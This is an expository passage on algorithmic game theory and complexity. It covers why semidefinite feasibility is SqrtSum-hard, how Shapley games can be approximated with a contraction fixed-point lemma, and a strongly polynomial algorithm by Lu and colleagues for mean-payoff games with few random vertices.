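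Semidefinite feasibility is the problem of deciding whether some matrix satisfies given linear conditions and is also positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of a number being at least zero. Condon's games, mean-payoff games and parity games can all be reduced to this problem. This used to suggest that a polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite feasibility would be hard to find, since it would also have solved all these games in polynomial time.

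This reason for thinking semidefinite feasibility is hard no longer holds, but there is another that doesn't depend on games. The matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, a) is positive semidefinite exactly when x² ≤ a, so a semidefinite program can require numbers x₁, …, xₙ with xᵢ² ≤ aᵢ for every i and a sum of at least k. Such numbers exist exactly when √a₁ + … + √aₙ ≥ k, and deciding this is the SqrtSum problem. Semidefinite feasibility is therefore at least as hard as SqrtSum.

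The difficulty of solving the equations with maximums, minimums and negative coefficients from the discussion of Condon's certificates is less clear. In general, halting systems of this kind are at least as hard as simple stochastic games, but this is little evidence of their difficulty now that those games can be solved in polynomial time. The systems still lack a polynomial-time algorithm, and Chatterjee and colleagues show that neither value iteration nor strategy improvement always converges on them. The extremal-price method covers some of them, because it doesn't require f to be monotone. It finds approximate solutions if the absolute values of the coefficients in each expression add up to at most 1 and the update keeps all the unknowns within fixed bounds.

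Fearnley, Gordon and their co-authors conjectured that finding fixed points of contraction maps is UEOPL-complete. The fixed-point lemma also makes this implausible, at least for maps that contract the largest coordinate difference. If the problem were UEOPL-complete for these maps, every problem in UEOPL would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the cryptographic assumptions about repeated squaring would fail.

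### Simultaneous moves

The lemma also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the values of Shapley's games, where the players move simultaneously. Shapley's update contracts the largest coordinate difference between two value vectors, and evaluating it requires solving only one small one-shot game per state by linear programming. After we scale the payoffs to fit the range the method needs, the time is polynomial in the number of digits of the smallest stopping probability, so the algorithm can efficiently handle games that stop with probability 2⁻⁵⁴ per round.

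The method can compute as many digits as we like of an irrational value such as 2√2 − 2, but finding exact optimal strategies is still SqrtSum-hard, as Hansen and Nie report.

Adding a stopping chance doesn't help in the same way with concurrent reachability games. The chance would have to be so small that the game rarely stops before a careful player succeeds. In Purgatory, a near-optimal runner needs doubly exponentially small probabilities, so the stopping chance would have to be about as small or smaller. The method would then have to process numbers with exponentially many digits.

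### Strongly polynomial time

A polynomial-time algorithm may need more steps when the numbers in its input get longer. Huiberts gives the example of the ellipsoid method for linear programming, where both the number of operations and the time for each one grow with the number of digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations does not grow with the number of digits. Condon's games contain no numbers apart from fair coin tosses, so the distinction matters only for games with arbitrary rewards and probabilities.

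Lu and colleagues prove that mean-payoff games can be solved in strongly polynomial time when the number k of random vertices is fixed. Their algorithm finds exact values and optimal positional strategies in N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is the number of vertices and edges plus 2.

For games without random vertices, the algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The gap between the two guarantees bounds how far the strategies are from optimal, and each round at least halves it. With halving alone, the number of rounds could depend on the size of the rewards. If the rewards are 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, reducing the gap from 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 takes about 332 halvings. But a gap near 10⁵⁰ can't arise from these rewards, so the algorithm skips most of that range. Lu and colleagues show that all possible gaps fall into polynomially many narrow ranges, whatever the rewards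 are, which limits the number of rounds. Each round replaces the rewards with short whole numbers that lead to the same comparisons, then applies the fixed-point method.

The algorithm then handles random vertices one at a time. In the main example, suppose we replace u with an ending worth x. The other values are then a = x, w = x/2 and b = x/2, so the coin toss at u would be worth (1 + b)/2 = 1/2 + x/4. This is more than x if x is below 2/3 and less than x if x is above 2/3. We can therefore tell from a single trial whether the true value of u is above or below any number we choose. For instance, x = 1/2 gives 5/8, so u is worth more than 1/2.

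The algorithm solves the game with one fewer random vertex while treating the value of u as an unknown. Whenever it must compare two numbers, it runs one trial to learn which is larger. This avoids searching for u's value by repeated halving, which would again depend on the number of digits. A solver that takes T steps makes at most T comparisons, and each trial takes about T steps, so every random vertex roughly squares the running time. If a game without random vertices takes N³ steps, one random vertex gives about N⁶, two give N¹² and ten give N³⁰⁷². For games with fair coins and a target to reach, the 2ᵏ bound of Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen is much better.

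*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* cites a 2026 proof that strategy improvement isn't strongly polynomial even with a single player and no chance moves, although Post and Ye had shown that the simplex method is strongly polynomial in that case. The bound of Lu and colleagues is no longer polynomial when the number of random vertices can grow with the input. The extremal-price method still solves these games in polynomial time, but its number of steps depends on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.
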